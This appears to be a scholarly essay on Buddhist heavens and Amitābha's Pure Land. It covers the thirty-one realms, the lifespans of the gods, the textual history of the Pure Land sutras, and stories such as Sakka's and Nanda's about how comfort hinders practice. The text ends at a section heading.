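# Buddhist Heavens and the Pure Land: Paradise as Comfort and Paradise as a Place to Practise

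## Rebirth, heavens and buddha-fields

Buddhist texts describe a universe of many worlds, some of them very pleasant. In the heavens, gods enjoy themselves for millions of years, then die and are reborn elsewhere, often lower down. The scriptures of the Mahāyāna, a broad movement that arose in Indian Buddhism around the start of the Common Era, add another kind of good world, one that a buddha has prepared for others to live and practise in. The best known is Sukhāvatī, the "Land of Bliss" of the Buddha Amitābha, which English writers usually call the Pure Land. It resembles a heaven in being bright, comfortable and free of pain, but its devotees have always claimed that the people there go on to awakening and do not fall back.

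### Karma, merit and awakening

In Buddhist thought, a being passes from life to life, and its karma decides the next one. Karma (kamma in Pali, the language of the oldest complete Buddhist canon) means action. Gethin (1997), in *Cosmology and meditation*, stresses that this action is at root mental, an intention that leads to acts of body and speech. Unwholesome intentions lead to the hells, to animal birth or to the realm of hungry ghosts. Generosity and moral restraint lead to human birth or to one of the lower heavens, and meditation leads to the higher ones.

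Merit (puñña) is the beneficial force of good deeds. In *Visakhuposatha Sutta*, a translation of a discourse on lay practice, Khantipalo describes it as good karma that cleanses the doer's mind and says people make it through giving, moral conduct and meditation. Merit brings a pleasant rebirth, but the pleasant life uses it up, so no heaven is permanent. *The Thirty-one Planes of Existence*, Access to Insight's reference chart of the realms, points out that the hells are impermanent too.

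Awakening is the liberating insight that ends rebirth. Early texts divide the path to it into stages. A stream-enterer, at the first stage, can no longer be reborn in a miserable realm. A non-returner, at the third, will be reborn only in a group of high heavens called the Pure Abodes, and completes the path there. An arahant has already completed it. In Mahāyāna texts, awakening means above all becoming a buddha, who finds the path and teaches it to others. Merit alone achieves none of this, so a generous person may be reborn in heaven and then in a lower realm any number of times.

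### The three spheres

The standard map has thirty-one realms in three spheres. The lowest is the sense-pleasure sphere, where the five senses dominate experience. It has eleven realms: the hells, animals, hungry ghosts, the asuras (quarrelsome demons), human beings, and six heavens of devas, or gods. Humans live on four continents around a central mountain, Sineru or Sumeru. Those on the northern continent, Uttarakuru, have plenty without working or owning property.

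The form sphere lies above this and has sixteen heavens. Beings reach it through jhāna (Sanskrit dhyāna), a state of deep meditative absorption, and live there in refined bodies of light. The formless sphere has four realms, whose inhabitants are minds without bodies. According to Access to Insight, beings without bodies cannot hear the Buddha's teaching. Gethin gives the lifespan in the highest realm as 84,000 aeons.

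Access to Insight uses "heavens" only for the two upper spheres. Gethin also includes the six realms of sense-pleasure gods, and this wider sense is more common in English.

This scheme took time to form. Gornall (2025) observes in *Conceptualising the World in Pali Literature* that the Buddha never gives an ordered overview of the cosmos in the early Pali discourses, where the most common division is between this world and the next. The list of thirty-one realms appears in the *Vibhaṅga*, a book of the Abhidhamma, the part of the canon that systematises the teaching. Later schools still disagreed about the higher realms. Sotomura (2015) compares Chinese translations of Indian texts in *The Buddhist Heavens 天* and finds sixteen, seventeen or eighteen heavens in the form sphere, depending on the school. Some schools gave the formless realms no location. The sense-pleasure heavens vary much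 less, though a few lists add a separate one for Māra, the tempter who personifies delusion and desire.

Life ends even in the high heavens, and the Abhidharma writers worked out why it must. If a god of the form sphere had only wholesome states of mind, all his karma would be good, he would keep earning the same blissful life, and he would have escaped suffering for ever without awakening. Gethin explains that the system therefore has to allow such gods some unwholesome thoughts, though none that involve hatred. The worlds themselves also perish. At the end of an aeon, fire usually destroys everything up to and including the heavens of the first jhāna. Water sometimes reaches those of the second, and wind those of the third. Only the heavens of the fourth jhāna and the formless realms always survive, though their inhabitants still die.

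### How long the gods live

The traditional lifespans for the six sense-pleasure heavens come from a discourse translated by Khantipalo. In it the Buddha teaches Visākhā, a generous lay follower, about the uposatha, a day on which lay people keep eight precepts, which include abstaining from sex, evening meals, entertainments and soft beds. He tells her that kingship over sixteen rich countries is not worth a sixteenth part of such a day, because human rule is miserable compared with heavenly bliss. He then gives the length of a day and of a life in each heaven. The discourse is meant to encourage, and it contains no warning against wanting to go to these heavens.

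A heavenly year has twelve months of thirty days, or 360 days. In the lowest heaven, one day equals 50 human years, so a year there equals 18,000 human years and a life of 500 such years equals 9 million. In the Heaven of the Thirty-three, one day equals 100 human years and a life lasts 1,000 heavenly years, which equals 36 million human years.

| Heaven | What marks it out | One day, in human years | Lifespan, in heavenly years | Lifespan, in human years |
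|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Great Kings | Home of celestial musicians and tree spirits | 50 | 500 | 9 million |
| Thirty-three | Sakka (Sanskrit Śakra) rules it | 100 | 1,000 | 36 million |
| Yāma | Its gods live in the air, free of difficulties | 200 | 2,000 | 144 million |
| Tuṣita | Maitreya, the next buddha, waits there | 400 | 4,000 | 576 million |
| Nimmānarati | Its gods delight in things they create | 800 | 8,000 | 2,304 million |
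| Paranimmitavasavatti | Its gods enjoy what others create for them | 1,600 | 16,000 | 9,216 million |

Each step up doubles both the length of a day and the number of years lived, so the lifespan in human years quadruples. For the nth heaven it is 9 million × 4ⁿ⁻¹ human years, which for the sixth gives 9 million × 1,024 = 9,216 million. All six results agree with the totals in Khantipalo's notes. In a neighbouring discourse in the same collection, the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, the Buddha gives monks the same figures for the lowest heaven.

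The regular doubling is plainly schematic, but it conveys a sense of proportion. A human life of eighty years lasts about nineteen hours in the time of the Thirty-three. A god's life there would look like immortality to a human being, and the god might come to mistake it for immortality too. In the texts, the gods are most often criticised for heedlessness (pamāda), a loss of mindful care.

### Places or states of mind

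Modern readers disagree about what these realms are. Burley (2017), in *Conundrums of Buddhist Cosmology and Psychology*, distinguishes literalists, who take the texts to describe regions of space and time, from psychologizers, who take them to describe moods and emotions. The Thai monk Buddhadāsa, for example, taught that hell in the deeper sense is anxiety, so anyone consumed by it has already fallen in. A third group holds that the texts describe one reality in two vocabularies. Burley places Gethin in this group. Gethin argues that the texts support both readings because each level of meditation has a matching level of the cosmos. The two differ mainly in time scale, he says, since a mind may pass through several levels in moments while a being stays at one for ages. Burley replies that this position tends to slip from one reality into two parallel ones. He also objects to a purely psychological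 reading, because without rebirth after death it is hard to say what nirvana, the end of rebirth, releases anyone from. This problem is serious for the Pure Land, which people hope to reach after they die. The psychological reading works better for the gods, whose trouble with comfort is easy to recognise within a single life.

### Bodhisattvas and their fields

The central figure of the Mahāyāna is the bodhisattva, someone who has vowed to become a buddha for the sake of all beings. A buddha needs somewhere to teach, and Mahāyāna texts call that world his buddha-field (buddhakṣetra). Our own world is the field of Śākyamuni, the historical Buddha, and it is impure. Other fields are pure, and a bodhisattva's career normally includes purifying his or her future field. Amitābha's pure field is Sukhāvatī. Another buddha, Akṣobhya, has one called Abhirati, which may have attracted a following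 earlier, and the scripture about it may be older than any about Amitābha.

The buddha Amitābha ("limitless light") is also called Amitāyus ("limitless life"), and Japanese Buddhists call him Amida. *The Three Pure Land Sutras* (Inagaki and Stewart, 2003) places his land far to the west and outside the round of rebirth, so it is not on the map of thirty-one realms. He was once a monk, Dharmākara, who made vows about the world he would one day have, and fulfilled them. Pure Land Buddhists call the working of those vows other-power, in contrast to a practitioner's own effort. His land differs most clearly from a heaven in its promise of non-retrogression, the state from which a practitioner can no longer fall back on the way to awakening.

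### The three scriptures

Amitābha appears throughout Mahāyāna literature. Inagaki and Stewart cite the Japanese scholar Fujita Kōtatsu, who counted 290 scriptures and treatises that mention Amitābha and his land among the 2,184 texts in the standard modern edition of the Chinese canon. The Japanese monk Hōnen (1133–1212) chose three sutras, scriptures in the form of discourses by the Buddha, and these became the core of the tradition.

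The *Larger Sutra* tells the story of Dharmākara, describes the land that resulted and explains who may enter it. The *Smaller Sutra* briefly describes the same land and gives a long list of buddhas who praise it. The *Contemplation Sutra* opens with Prince Ajātaśatru imprisoning his father, King Bimbisāra, and then his mother, Queen Vaidehī, for smuggling food to the king. She asks the Buddha for a land without sorrow. He shows her many buddha-fields, she chooses Amitābha's, and he teaches her a series of visualisations that begins with the setting sun.

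The textual history of the *Larger Sutra* is unusually complicated. Harrison, Hartmann and Matsuda (2002), in *Larger Sukhāvatīvyūhasūtra*, list five surviving Chinese versions and correct several traditional attributions. The oldest almost certainly comes from Lokakṣema, who worked around 170–190, and the next is probably a revision of it from 220–250. The version that East Asian Buddhists treat as standard is attributed to a third-century translator but most likely dates from 421. Two more followed, in 706–713 and in 991 (Inagaki and Stewart put the last at 980). A Tibetan translation dates from the early ninth century. The complete Sanskrit manuscripts all seem to come from Nepal, and the oldest is no earlier than the twelfth century, roughly a thousand years later than the first Chinese version.

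These versions differ in substance. Xiao, in a study of the oldest version, notes that the two earliest contain twenty-four vows. The standard text has forty-eight. A long passage on five evils, near the end of the standard text, is almost certainly a Chinese addition. Without an early Sanskrit copy, scholars could not tell whether other peculiarities of the oldest translation came from India or China. Harrison and colleagues later made a partial check possible by publishing fragments of three leaves, probably from Afghanistan and of the sixth or seventh century. The fragments match no known version. The sutra evidently circulated in several forms at once, so a claim about Amitābha's vows applies to a particular version. The usual numbering follows the Chinese text of forty-eight.

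The other two sutras are shorter, and their histories seem simpler. Kumārajīva, a translator from Central Asia, put the *Smaller Sutra* into Chinese in about 402, and a Sanskrit text also survives. Tradition credits the Chinese *Contemplation Sutra* to Kālayaśas, who worked in the second quarter of the fifth century. No Sanskrit original has been found, and many scholars suspect that the text was composed in Central Asia or China.

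### Is "pure land" a Chinese idea?

For several decades, scholars writing in English have said that the term "pure land" (Chinese jingtu) has no Sanskrit original. Fujita wrote that the Chinese coined it. Jan Nattier, a historian of Indian Buddhism, agreed and suggested that translators had confused the words for "array" (vyūha) and "pure" (viśuddha), which sound more alike in the spoken dialects of India than in Sanskrit. If they were right, much of the Pure Land outlook might also be East Asian.

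Jenkins (2026), in *Sanskrit Antecedents for the Expression ‘Pure Land’ and Its Related Cosmology*, disputes this with a long list of examples. The phrase pariśuddhaṃ buddhakṣetram, "purified buddha-field", occurs seven times in the Sanskrit *Vimalakīrtinirdeśa*, a popular Mahāyāna sutra, and the *Lotus Sutra* has ten comparable expressions. Chinese translators were using equivalents by the second and third centuries, and where the Sanskrit of such texts survives, it has matching words in the same passages. Fujita himself had pointed to some of these phrases, so his followers seem to have hardened his position.

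Jenkins calls the article preliminary. The Sanskrit copies are much later than the translations they are supposed to explain. The Sanskrit sutras on Sukhāvatī also lack a direct equivalent of "pure land", except perhaps in the Afghan fragments, although the longer sutra says that Dharmākara purified his field. Still, the claim that Sanskrit had no such expression now looks wrong. The older view holds only in a narrower form, that Chinese translators used "pure land" far more freely than their originals did, often where the Sanskrit has only "buddha-field".

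Jenkins also argues that Indian Buddhists modelled the pure lands on the heavens they already knew. Light, long life and bliss (sukha, as in Sukhāvatī) characterised the gods long before anyone associated them with Amitābha's land, and descriptions of that land often present it as better than a heaven.

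## How comfort stops practice in the heavens

Buddhist writers object that the gods who enjoy the light, long life and bliss of the heavens stop practising, and then fall. They rarely object to these things in themselves. They give several reasons for the failure, which do not all apply to the same heavens: the gods feel too little pain to be alarmed, pleasure keeps them too busy, they believe that their life will never end, or they use up merit without replacing it.

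### Too little pain

The most systematic account is in the *Abhidharmakośa*, a verse summary of Abhidharma doctrine by Vasubandhu, an Indian monk of about the fifth century. Its sixth chapter describes the path to awakening. The decisive stage is the "path of seeing", fifteen moments in which a practitioner sees four truths directly for the first time: suffering, its origin, its end and the way to end it. In the sixteenth moment the practitioner becomes a stream-enterer, or reaches a higher stage if earlier meditation has already removed enough craving.

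Vasubandhu denies that a god can begin the path in the form or formless spheres. In Pruden's translation of the *Abhidharmakośa*, his reason is that "disgust" is absent there. This is saṃvega, the shock at impermanence and suffering that moves a person to practise. The first truth is that everything in the round of rebirth is suffering, even what feels pleasant, and few people come to think so without having been hurt. In the second chapter, which Wisdom Library publishes in English, Vasubandhu excludes both bodily and mental disagreeable feeling from the form sphere. A god there feels only pleasure or calm, so he never has the shock he needs to begin.

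A being can still finish the path outside the sense-pleasure sphere, because only the first three stages require that sphere. Vasubandhu holds that a being may become an arahant in any of the three spheres, and he quotes a scripture: "Here one undertakes, and there one achieves."

That sphere includes the six lower heavens, so the argument from painlessness does not apply to their gods, who can still be frightened and bereaved. Vasubandhu places a milder restriction on them. The earliest roots of liberation come from hearing the teaching and reflecting on it, and beings plant these roots only in a human life. The quickest practitioner then reaches deliverance within three lives.

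The assumption that only felt pain can produce the shock is doubtful, because a god might also get it from being told that he will die, provided he is listening. In an early discourse that compares the Buddha's teaching to a lion's roar, long-lived gods in high palaces are terrified to learn that impermanence applies to them.

### Distraction

Sakka, who rules the Thirty-three, is the standard example of a god who hears the teaching and does nothing about it. The *Cūḷataṇhāsaṅkhaya Sutta*, translated by Ñanamoli and Bodhi, tells the story. Sakka visits the Buddha and asks how, in brief, a monk is freed by the destruction of craving. The Buddha answers that the monk hears that nothing is worth adhering to and comes to understand everything in that light. The monk then contemplates the impermanence of whatever he feels, pleasant or painful, until he stops clinging and attains nirvana. Sakka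 is delighted and vanishes. Moggallāna, a leading disciple famous for his supernormal powers, has been sitting nearby and wonders whether Sakka understood any of it. He follows Sakka to heaven and finds him in a pleasure park, surrounded by music.

Moggallāna asks to hear the teaching. Sakka replies that he is very busy with his own affairs and those of the other gods, and that even things he has learned well suddenly vanish from his mind. Then he changes the subject to the palace he built after defeating the asuras. It has 100 towers, each with 700 upper chambers, and each chamber has seven nymphs, who have seven maids each. He shows Moggallāna round. Moggallāna politely credits the palace to Sakka's past merit, but thinks that Sakka is "living much too negligently", and shakes the whole building with his toe. According to the Pali commentary, he does this by willing the foundations to become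 like water. Once Sakka's hair is standing on end, Moggallāna asks again, and Sakka recites the teaching in full.

Sakka had evidently stopped attending to the teaching rather than forgotten it, since a fright was enough to bring it back. The Pali verb for what Moggallāna does to him comes from the same root as saṃvega, so a god of the lower heavens can receive this shock if somebody delivers it. Ñanamoli and Bodhi add that Sakka was already a stream-enterer. Comfort could keep him from advancing further, though it could not undo that attainment.

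The story partly mocks another religion. Sakka is the Buddhist form of Indra, the warrior king of the gods in the older Vedic hymns. Anālayo (2011), in *Śakra and the Destruction of Craving*, connects Sakka's role in early Buddhist texts with inclusivism, the practice of adopting another religion's gods as subordinates. An author with that aim had reason to make Sakka look vain, whatever he thought about heavens. But the tale was not confined to one school's scriptures, since Anālayo finds parallels in two collections that survive in Chinese.

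Sakka keeps his throne, but other gods do worse. In a long discourse on wrong views, the Buddha describes a class of gods who spend ages in laughter and sport until their mindfulness fails and they fall. Wisdom Library's *The Brahmajāla Sutta* translates their name as "Debauched by Pleasure", and other translators call them "corrupted by play". According to the Pali commentator, they fall because they enjoy themselves so much that they forget to eat, and their bodies are so delicate that one missed meal kills them. This is absurd, but it matters to the theory. Commentators count lack of food as a separate cause of death among the gods, alongside the end of the lifespan, the end of merit and anger, so a heedless god can die before he has used up his merit.

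### Mistaking a long life for a permanent one

The same discourse describes how belief in an eternal creator might arise. After a world has perished and begun to form again, one god appears in it before the rest. The later arrivals find him already there and conclude that he made them. Eventually one of them dies, becomes a human ascetic and remembers only that one earlier life. He teaches that the creator is eternal and that the beings he created are not, although he has observed only that the first god outlived him.

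Baka, a god of the first-jhāna heavens, makes this mistake about himself. In a discourse from the *Majjhima Nikāya*, he declares that his world is permanent and complete and that there is no escape beyond it. The Buddha goes up to correct him, and in the contest that follows Baka tries to disappear from the Buddha's sight and fails. The commentator attributes the error to forgetfulness. Baka had lived for 500 aeons in a higher heaven, then 64 in a lower one, then eight in one lower still. He remembered all this when he first arrived in his present world, but he has lived there so long that he has forgotten his descent and thinks this world is eternal.

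A god can mistake his heavenly life for permanent without having lived there long. Tan (2018), in *Nandana Sutta*, discusses a god who has only just arrived among the Thirty-three. Surrounded by nymphs in Nandana, the finest park there, he announces that nobody knows happiness until they have seen it. A goddess rebukes him with a maxim of the arahants, that all formations are impermanent. The commentator explains that the god believed his glory to be permanent and unshakeable. He was too new to have inferred this from experience. He believed it because he was elated, and millions of years might ordinarily have passed before anything contradicted him.

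Aśvaghoṣa, a Buddhist poet who wrote in Sanskrit around the first or second century, compares gods who meditate to fish that have swum into a net. In Cross's translation of *Canto 11*, the fish move about contentedly in the pond because they do not know what has happened to them. The gods likewise think they have reached their goal and are secure. Someone who believes this has no reason to practise, even if he is neither lazy nor sensual. This makes the mistake more dangerous in the upper heavens, which the gods reached by meditating well.

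### Spending merit

Even a god who is neither distracted nor deluded lives on merit, and Buddhist writers assume that gods use it up faster than they make it. Tan compares life in heaven to a long holiday at a resort on borrowed money, with no new income. The lack of income is the important part of the comparison. The loan is not quite right, because the god earned the merit in earlier lives.

Giving is one source of merit, but it is difficult in a place where nobody needs anything. In one story in the *Udāna*, an early collection of short discourses, Sakka comes down to earth disguised as a poor weaver to put food in the bowl of the ascetic monk Mahākassapa, apparently because he could not find a suitable recipient in heaven. When the monk recognises him and tells him not to do it again, Sakka protests that gods need merit too.

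Aśvaghoṣa compares a god to a prisoner out on bail, who enjoys the comforts of home and goes back to prison when his time is up. In Cross's translation, a god may return to the human world after his time in heaven, as if to his own house after a spell away, but if his residual good has run out, he goes to the animals, the departed or the hells.

The argument that comfort stops practice is strongest for the six lower heavens. In the form sphere, it depends on the few unwholesome thoughts that the Abhidharma writers attributed to the gods there.

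### Gods, northerners and Indians

If heaven is bad for practice, human life should be better for it. In a short discourse given in English in Dhamma.gift's *Respects*, the Buddha compares the gods of the Thirty-three with the people of two continents, Uttarakuru in the north and Jambudīpa (roughly India) in the south. He says each group surpasses the other two in three respects.

| People of Uttarakuru | Gods of the Thirty-three | People of Jambudīpa |
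|---|---|---|
| They are without selfishness and possessiveness | Lifespan | They are heroes |
| Their lifespan is fixed | Beauty | They are mindful |
| Their living conditions are exceptional | Happiness | People live the spiritual life there |

The first column is uncertain because the Pali has four terms for the three points, and the last term varies between editions. The translator at Dhamma.gift treats the first two terms as one point and admits that "living conditions" is a guess. Hare, in *Ṭhāna Suttaṃ*, takes the last term as a heading, "special qualities", and counts unselfishness and lack of greed separately. In the third column, the edition Hare translated has surā, "strong drink", where the sense requires sūrā. He corrects it, so that the Indians excel in courage.

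On either reading, the gods are ahead only in length of life, looks and enjoyment. The commentator on this discourse blames their happiness for their lack of steady mindfulness. Another commentary, which Tan translates, rules out the holy life both in heaven, because continuous enjoyment makes the gods negligent, and in hell, because the suffering is extreme. Beings in hell therefore do no better, although Hare's note could be taken to mean that they do. Human life mixes pleasure and pain: "Right here both hell and heaven are seen and felt." This is the usual Buddhist argument that human birth is best for practice, because people have enough trouble to alarm them and enough relief to do something about it.

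That argument is about a typical human life. Many people live close to one extreme or the other, and the same reasoning would count against a very rich or very wretched human birth. A mixture of pleasure and pain only removes two obstacles to practice and doesn't guarantee that anyone practises.

The third Indian advantage concerns where the teachers are rather than comfort. Hare reports the commentator's explanation that buddhas, including the "silent" ones who awaken alone, arise only in Jambudīpa and make the path known there. A heaven with a buddha living in it would not have this disadvantage, though its gods might still be too happy to keep their minds steady. The comparison also covers only the second-lowest heaven, and it was addressed to an Indian audience.

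### Uttarakuru

The people of Uttarakuru are a harder case than the gods, because they do not seem greedy. The best-known description of them is in the *Āṭānāṭiya*, a discourse in the *Dīgha Nikāya*. In it Vessavaṇa, a divine king who rules in the north and who helped Sakka show off his palace, says that the people there own nothing and call nothing "mine". They neither plough nor sow. Their rice ripens by itself, sweet-smelling and already free of husks, and they only have to cook it. Vasubandhu gives them a life of a thousand years, with no early deaths, and a Pali commentator adds that they always go on to heaven.

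By ordinary moral standards Uttarakuru is an admirable society, yet some Buddhists count birth there as a misfortune. The Pali canon lists eight births or circumstances that are unsuitable for practice: the hells, animal birth, the realm of hungry ghosts, birth among certain long-lived gods, birth in a border region that monks and nuns do not reach, wrong views, a mind too dull to follow the teaching, and life at a time without a buddha. Uttarakuru is not among them. In the version that became common in East Asia, Uttarakuru often replaces the border region, and so appears among the "eight difficulties" along with the hells.

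One obstacle to practice in Uttarakuru is that no buddha appears there. Vasubandhu gives another. He says that beings plant the roots of liberation only in a human life, and his prose commentary limits this to three of the four continents, leaving out Uttarakuru, because either wisdom or disgust is missing everywhere else. His chapter on karma adds that the people of Uttarakuru can take on neither the monastic discipline nor its opposite, a settled commitment to doing harm. They do not steal, but they have never resolved not to, since their surroundings make such a decision unnecessary. They might steal if the rice stopped growing.

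The commentator whom Hare cites explains the northerners' unselfishness as freedom from craving. In strict doctrine, however, a person who is free from craving is an arahant, and the destruction of craving is what Sakka asked the Buddha about. The commentator presumably means only that the northerners do not crave property because they have no use for it. Plenty leads both groups to neglect practice, the gods because they are enjoying themselves and the northerners because they already behave well.

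### How gods die

In *Itivuttaka 83*, the Buddha lists five signs that a god is about to die. His garlands wither, his clothes get soiled, his armpits sweat, his body loses its brightness and he no longer enjoys his seat. The other gods notice and wish him a good destination, a good gain there and the good fortune to become well established. A monk asks what they mean, and the Buddha answers that the good destination is human birth, the gain is faith in his teaching, and being well established is holding that faith so firmly that nobody can destroy it. The gods hope that their friend will then practise giving, make enough merit for heaven and come back "again & again".

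The gods hope their friends will be reborn as humans, even though humans hope to become gods. Although the gods are heedless, they understand their situation fairly well, and they know that the human world is where people make merit and hear the teaching. But they give this advice to a friend who is already dying, and nothing suggests that they intend to follow it themselves.

In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Sakka's Questions*, gods with little merit worry gravely about their next life when they see the five signs. Those with a great deal of merit remember their good deeds, feel sure of rebirth in another high heaven and stay calm. Despite his past generosity, Sakka is not calm, because he is about to lose a realm 10,000 leagues wide, a palace 1,000 leagues tall, an assembly hall 300 leagues wide and a coral tree 100 leagues high. Evidently merit does not keep a god calm if he is attached to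 what it has brought him. Tan records a gentler tradition, in which gods who are about to die go to the Nandana grove and vanish while enjoying themselves there.

The sources disagree on how far the gods fall. The commentary on one discourse that Tan discusses says that celestial maidens will surely go to hell. Tan explains that a god whose last thought before death is distress at the five signs brings old bad karma to fruition. In another early discourse, in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, the Buddha describes four people who each master one of the four jhānas, enjoy it and are reborn in a matching heaven. They live there for one, two, four or 500 aeons. Ordinary people then go to hell or are reborn as animals or hungry ghosts, whereas a disciple of the Buddha attains nirvana from that heaven. The *Abhidhammatthasaṅgaha*, a medieval Pali manual, gives a milder account, in which a god of the form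 sphere cannot fall straight into a miserable realm and must first be reborn in a better place.

The milder view is easier to defend, because if every dying god went directly to hell, it would be pointless for the others to wish him a human birth. The discourse on the four jhānas does establish that a very long and refined heavenly life gives an ordinary person no protection once it ends.

The *Letter to a Friend*, traditionally attributed to the Indian philosopher Nāgārjuna, gives a king the same warning in verse. A person who has been Indra falls back to earth. Another who plays with nymphs in a heavenly river full of golden lotuses later enters the scalding river of hell, and one who enjoys the touch of heavenly women later feels hell's machines crush and cut him. The letter also lists the five signs and says that the pain of dying in heaven is greater than all the pleasure of living there.

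Aśvaghoṣa makes the same claim, and neither poet argues for it. A god of the Thirty-three may have had 36 million human years of pleasure, so the pain of his death would have to be extraordinary to outweigh it, unless we also count the miserable lives that follow. Aśvaghoṣa makes a better point in an earlier verse, where he asks what good that enjoyment has done for someone who is now suffering.

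### Nanda and the nymphs

The Buddha's half-brother Nanda was a monk who practised to get into heaven. In the older version of his story, the *Nanda Sutta* (translated by Ireland), Nanda wants to leave the order because he keeps thinking of a girl. On the day he left home, she looked up at him, her hair half-combed, and asked him to come back soon. The Buddha takes him by the arm to the heaven of the Thirty-three and shows him five hundred pink-footed nymphs. Nanda says that beside them the girl is like a monkey with its ears and nose cut off. The Buddha promises him the nymphs if he stays in the order, so he does.

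The other monks call Nanda a hireling when they hear of his bargain with the Buddha. Ashamed, he goes off to practise alone and becomes an arahant. When he comes to release the Buddha from the promise, the Buddha replies that it lapsed when Nanda's mind was freed.

Aśvaghoṣa turned this story into an epic, the *Saundarananda*, and gave much more space to the temptation and the case against it. In his version, translated by Cross in *Canto 10*, the woman is Nanda's wife, and the Buddha shows him a real one-eyed monkey on the way up to heaven. The trees there bear robes, jewellery and musical instruments as fruit. The nymphs are always young and available to anyone who has made merit. Nanda at once loses interest in his wife. Aśvaghoṣa explains that the Buddha is using passion to fight passion, as a man rubs soda ash into dirty clothes, making them dirtier to get them clean. The Buddha tells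 Nanda that he can win these women only by practice, and personally guarantees the result.

The treatment partly works. Nanda controls his senses, but only for the sake of what he will get later, and it makes him miserable and ugly. Ānanda, the monk who attends the Buddha, sees this and tells him, with some affection, that he finds it both funny and pitiable. He compares Nanda to a man who carries a heavy rock on his shoulder so that he will have something to sit on, and to a ram that backs away only in order to charge. Nanda is abstaining so that he can indulge later, and he is treating the practice as merchandise.

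Ānanda then argues that the nymphs are not worth wanting. Over countless lives Nanda has already won and lost such nymphs hundreds of times, so it is odd that he still wants them. Desire grows when it is satisfied, as a fire grows when brushwood is added. Life in heaven also always ends in separation, which is painful. Ānanda names people who reached heaven and came back: King Śibi, who had given his own flesh to a hawk to save another creature; Māndhātṛ, who shared Indra's throne; and Nahuṣa, who ruled the gods and turned into a snake. Meditation does not prevent such a fall either. The sage Udraka reached a bodiless state and will still be reborn as an animal, though Cross notes that an earlier editor, E. H. Johnston, thought this verse spurious.

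Most of this argument depends on heaven ending, so it would not apply to a pleasant world from which nobody fell. The point about desire would still apply, because a man who thirsts for pleasures would not be at peace even if he could keep them for ever. Ānanda still encourages Nanda to seek enjoyment, but of a kind that needs no music, women or ornaments and that he can have wherever he is, by turning his mind inward.

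## Gods who awaken: how far the charge holds

In the early discourses, thousands of gods reach the first stage of awakening, and the residents of one group of heavens all complete the path there. Modern summaries often turn the criticisms above into a rule that gods make no progress and must fall. The discourses contradict a stronger version of this rule, that nobody can awaken in heaven.

Stephen Jenkins also rejects the rule. He argues against it in "Heavenly Rebirth and Buddhist Soteriology", a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Buddhist Practice* (ed. Arai and Trainor, 2022), and repeats the argument more briefly in *Sanskrit Antecedents for the Expression ‘Pure Land’ and Its Related Cosmology*.

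### Jenkins's argument

Jenkins holds that the warning against heavenly birth concerns only the "long-lived" gods, whom he places in the formless realms, where nobody can hear the teaching. The same authors who warn against this birth also recommend other heavens. In a passage from the *Mahāvastu*, a Sanskrit life of the Buddha, a person avoids the eight births unsuitable for practice, goes to heaven and may even become Śakra or Brahmā there.

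He also denies that gods only use up merit. In the stories he collects, they build monuments for King Ashoka, arrange protection for monks and nuns before the annual rains retreat, and come down in crowds to hear the Buddha preach.

Jenkins's most important claim is that the Buddha's disciples do not fall. He bases this on discourses such as the one about the four jhānas, in which ordinary people go from heaven to a miserable realm while a disciple attains nirvana. He finds the same reasoning applied even to the third formless realm, whose gods live for 60,000 aeons and seem to be among the long-lived gods. If so, a disciple can complete the path even where nobody can hear a teacher. This fits Vasubandhu's view that practitioners begin in one place and finish in another.

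Jenkins goes beyond this evidence when he says that the danger of hell does not apply to "Buddhists". The discourse contrasts an uninstructed ordinary person with an "instructed noble disciple", a phrase that normally means someone who has reached a stage of awakening. Such a person is safe from the miserable realms wherever he lives, so his safety does not depend on being in heaven. Ordinary Buddhists have no such protection. Jenkins's own chapter includes the story of Buddhasiṃha, who had promised to come back from heaven and report to the philosopher Asaṅga, but lost himself in bliss there and later fell.

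### Which gods live too long

The list of eight unsuitable births comes from a discourse in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, where the Buddha identifies the gods only as "a certain order of long-lived gods". The Pali commentator takes these to be the non-percipient gods, who have bodies but no awareness. They live in the form sphere, at the level of the fourth jhāna, so he and Jenkins mean different gods. The two have similar reasons, though, since an unconscious god cannot hear the teaching either.

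Other commentators counted more gods as long-lived. The *Treatise on the Great Perfection of Wisdom*, a commentary traditionally credited to Nāgārjuna that survives only in Kumārajīva's Chinese translation, records several opinions. Some took the long-lived gods to be those of the highest formless realm, others those of all the formless realms, and others the non-percipient gods. Still others held that, except in the Pure Abodes, the gods of all four jhānas count because they are too attached to the taste of meditation. Jenkins concedes in a note that gods drunk with bliss sometimes count as well.

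Most of these readings leave out the six sense-pleasure heavens, so Jenkins is right that the list does not normally condemn the Heaven of the Thirty-three. In the same discourse, the Buddha describes the one right occasion for practice, when a buddha is teaching and an intelligent person is born in the central region, where monks and nuns can be found. This is a human birth, so the discourse does not recommend the sense-pleasure heavens either.

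### Sakka at the cave

The best-known god to awaken is Sakka. Ancient Buddhist Texts retells the story from a discourse in the *Dīgha Nikāya* and its commentary. Sakka first went to see the Buddha with only a few attendants. The Buddha saw that he was not yet ready to awaken and stayed in meditation, so Sakka left without meeting him. The Buddha foresaw that Sakka would return within two or three days, terrified by the signs of his death.

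When the signs appeared, Sakka first tried to think of a teacher outside Buddhism who could calm him and keep him on his throne, but found none. He then set out for the Buddha's cave with a large company of gods. He reasoned that at least one of them must be ready for awakening and that the Buddha would have to preach to that one. Gods usually visit around midnight, but Sakka was too anxious to wait and arrived before the local children had gone to bed.

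The Buddha said it was wonderful that Sakka had found the time. Sakka answered that the affairs of the Thirty-three had kept him away. The commentary describes some of these affairs. New gods appear fully grown, and if one appears on the boundary between two mansions, the owners quarrel over him. Sakka awards him to the nearer mansion, or to the one the new god is facing if the distances are equal. If the new god faces neither, Sakka keeps him.

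Sakka then put fourteen questions to the Buddha. After the answer about equanimity he became a stream-enterer, and so did 80,000 other gods.

Being a god does not rule out awakening, but Sakka awakened in the human world, in a cave near Rājagaha, and only after he had learned that he was about to lose everything. The same teacher had been available a few days earlier but could not bring him to awakening. This supports the previous section's argument that a comfortable god needs a shock.

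Sakka does not seem to have changed his habits much after becoming a stream-enterer. If Ñanamoli and Bodhi are right that he was already one when Moggallāna shook his palace, he had by then gone back to his parks and music. According to Jenkins, Sakka expects one more human birth and then nirvana in the highest of the Pure Abodes.

### Teachers in heaven

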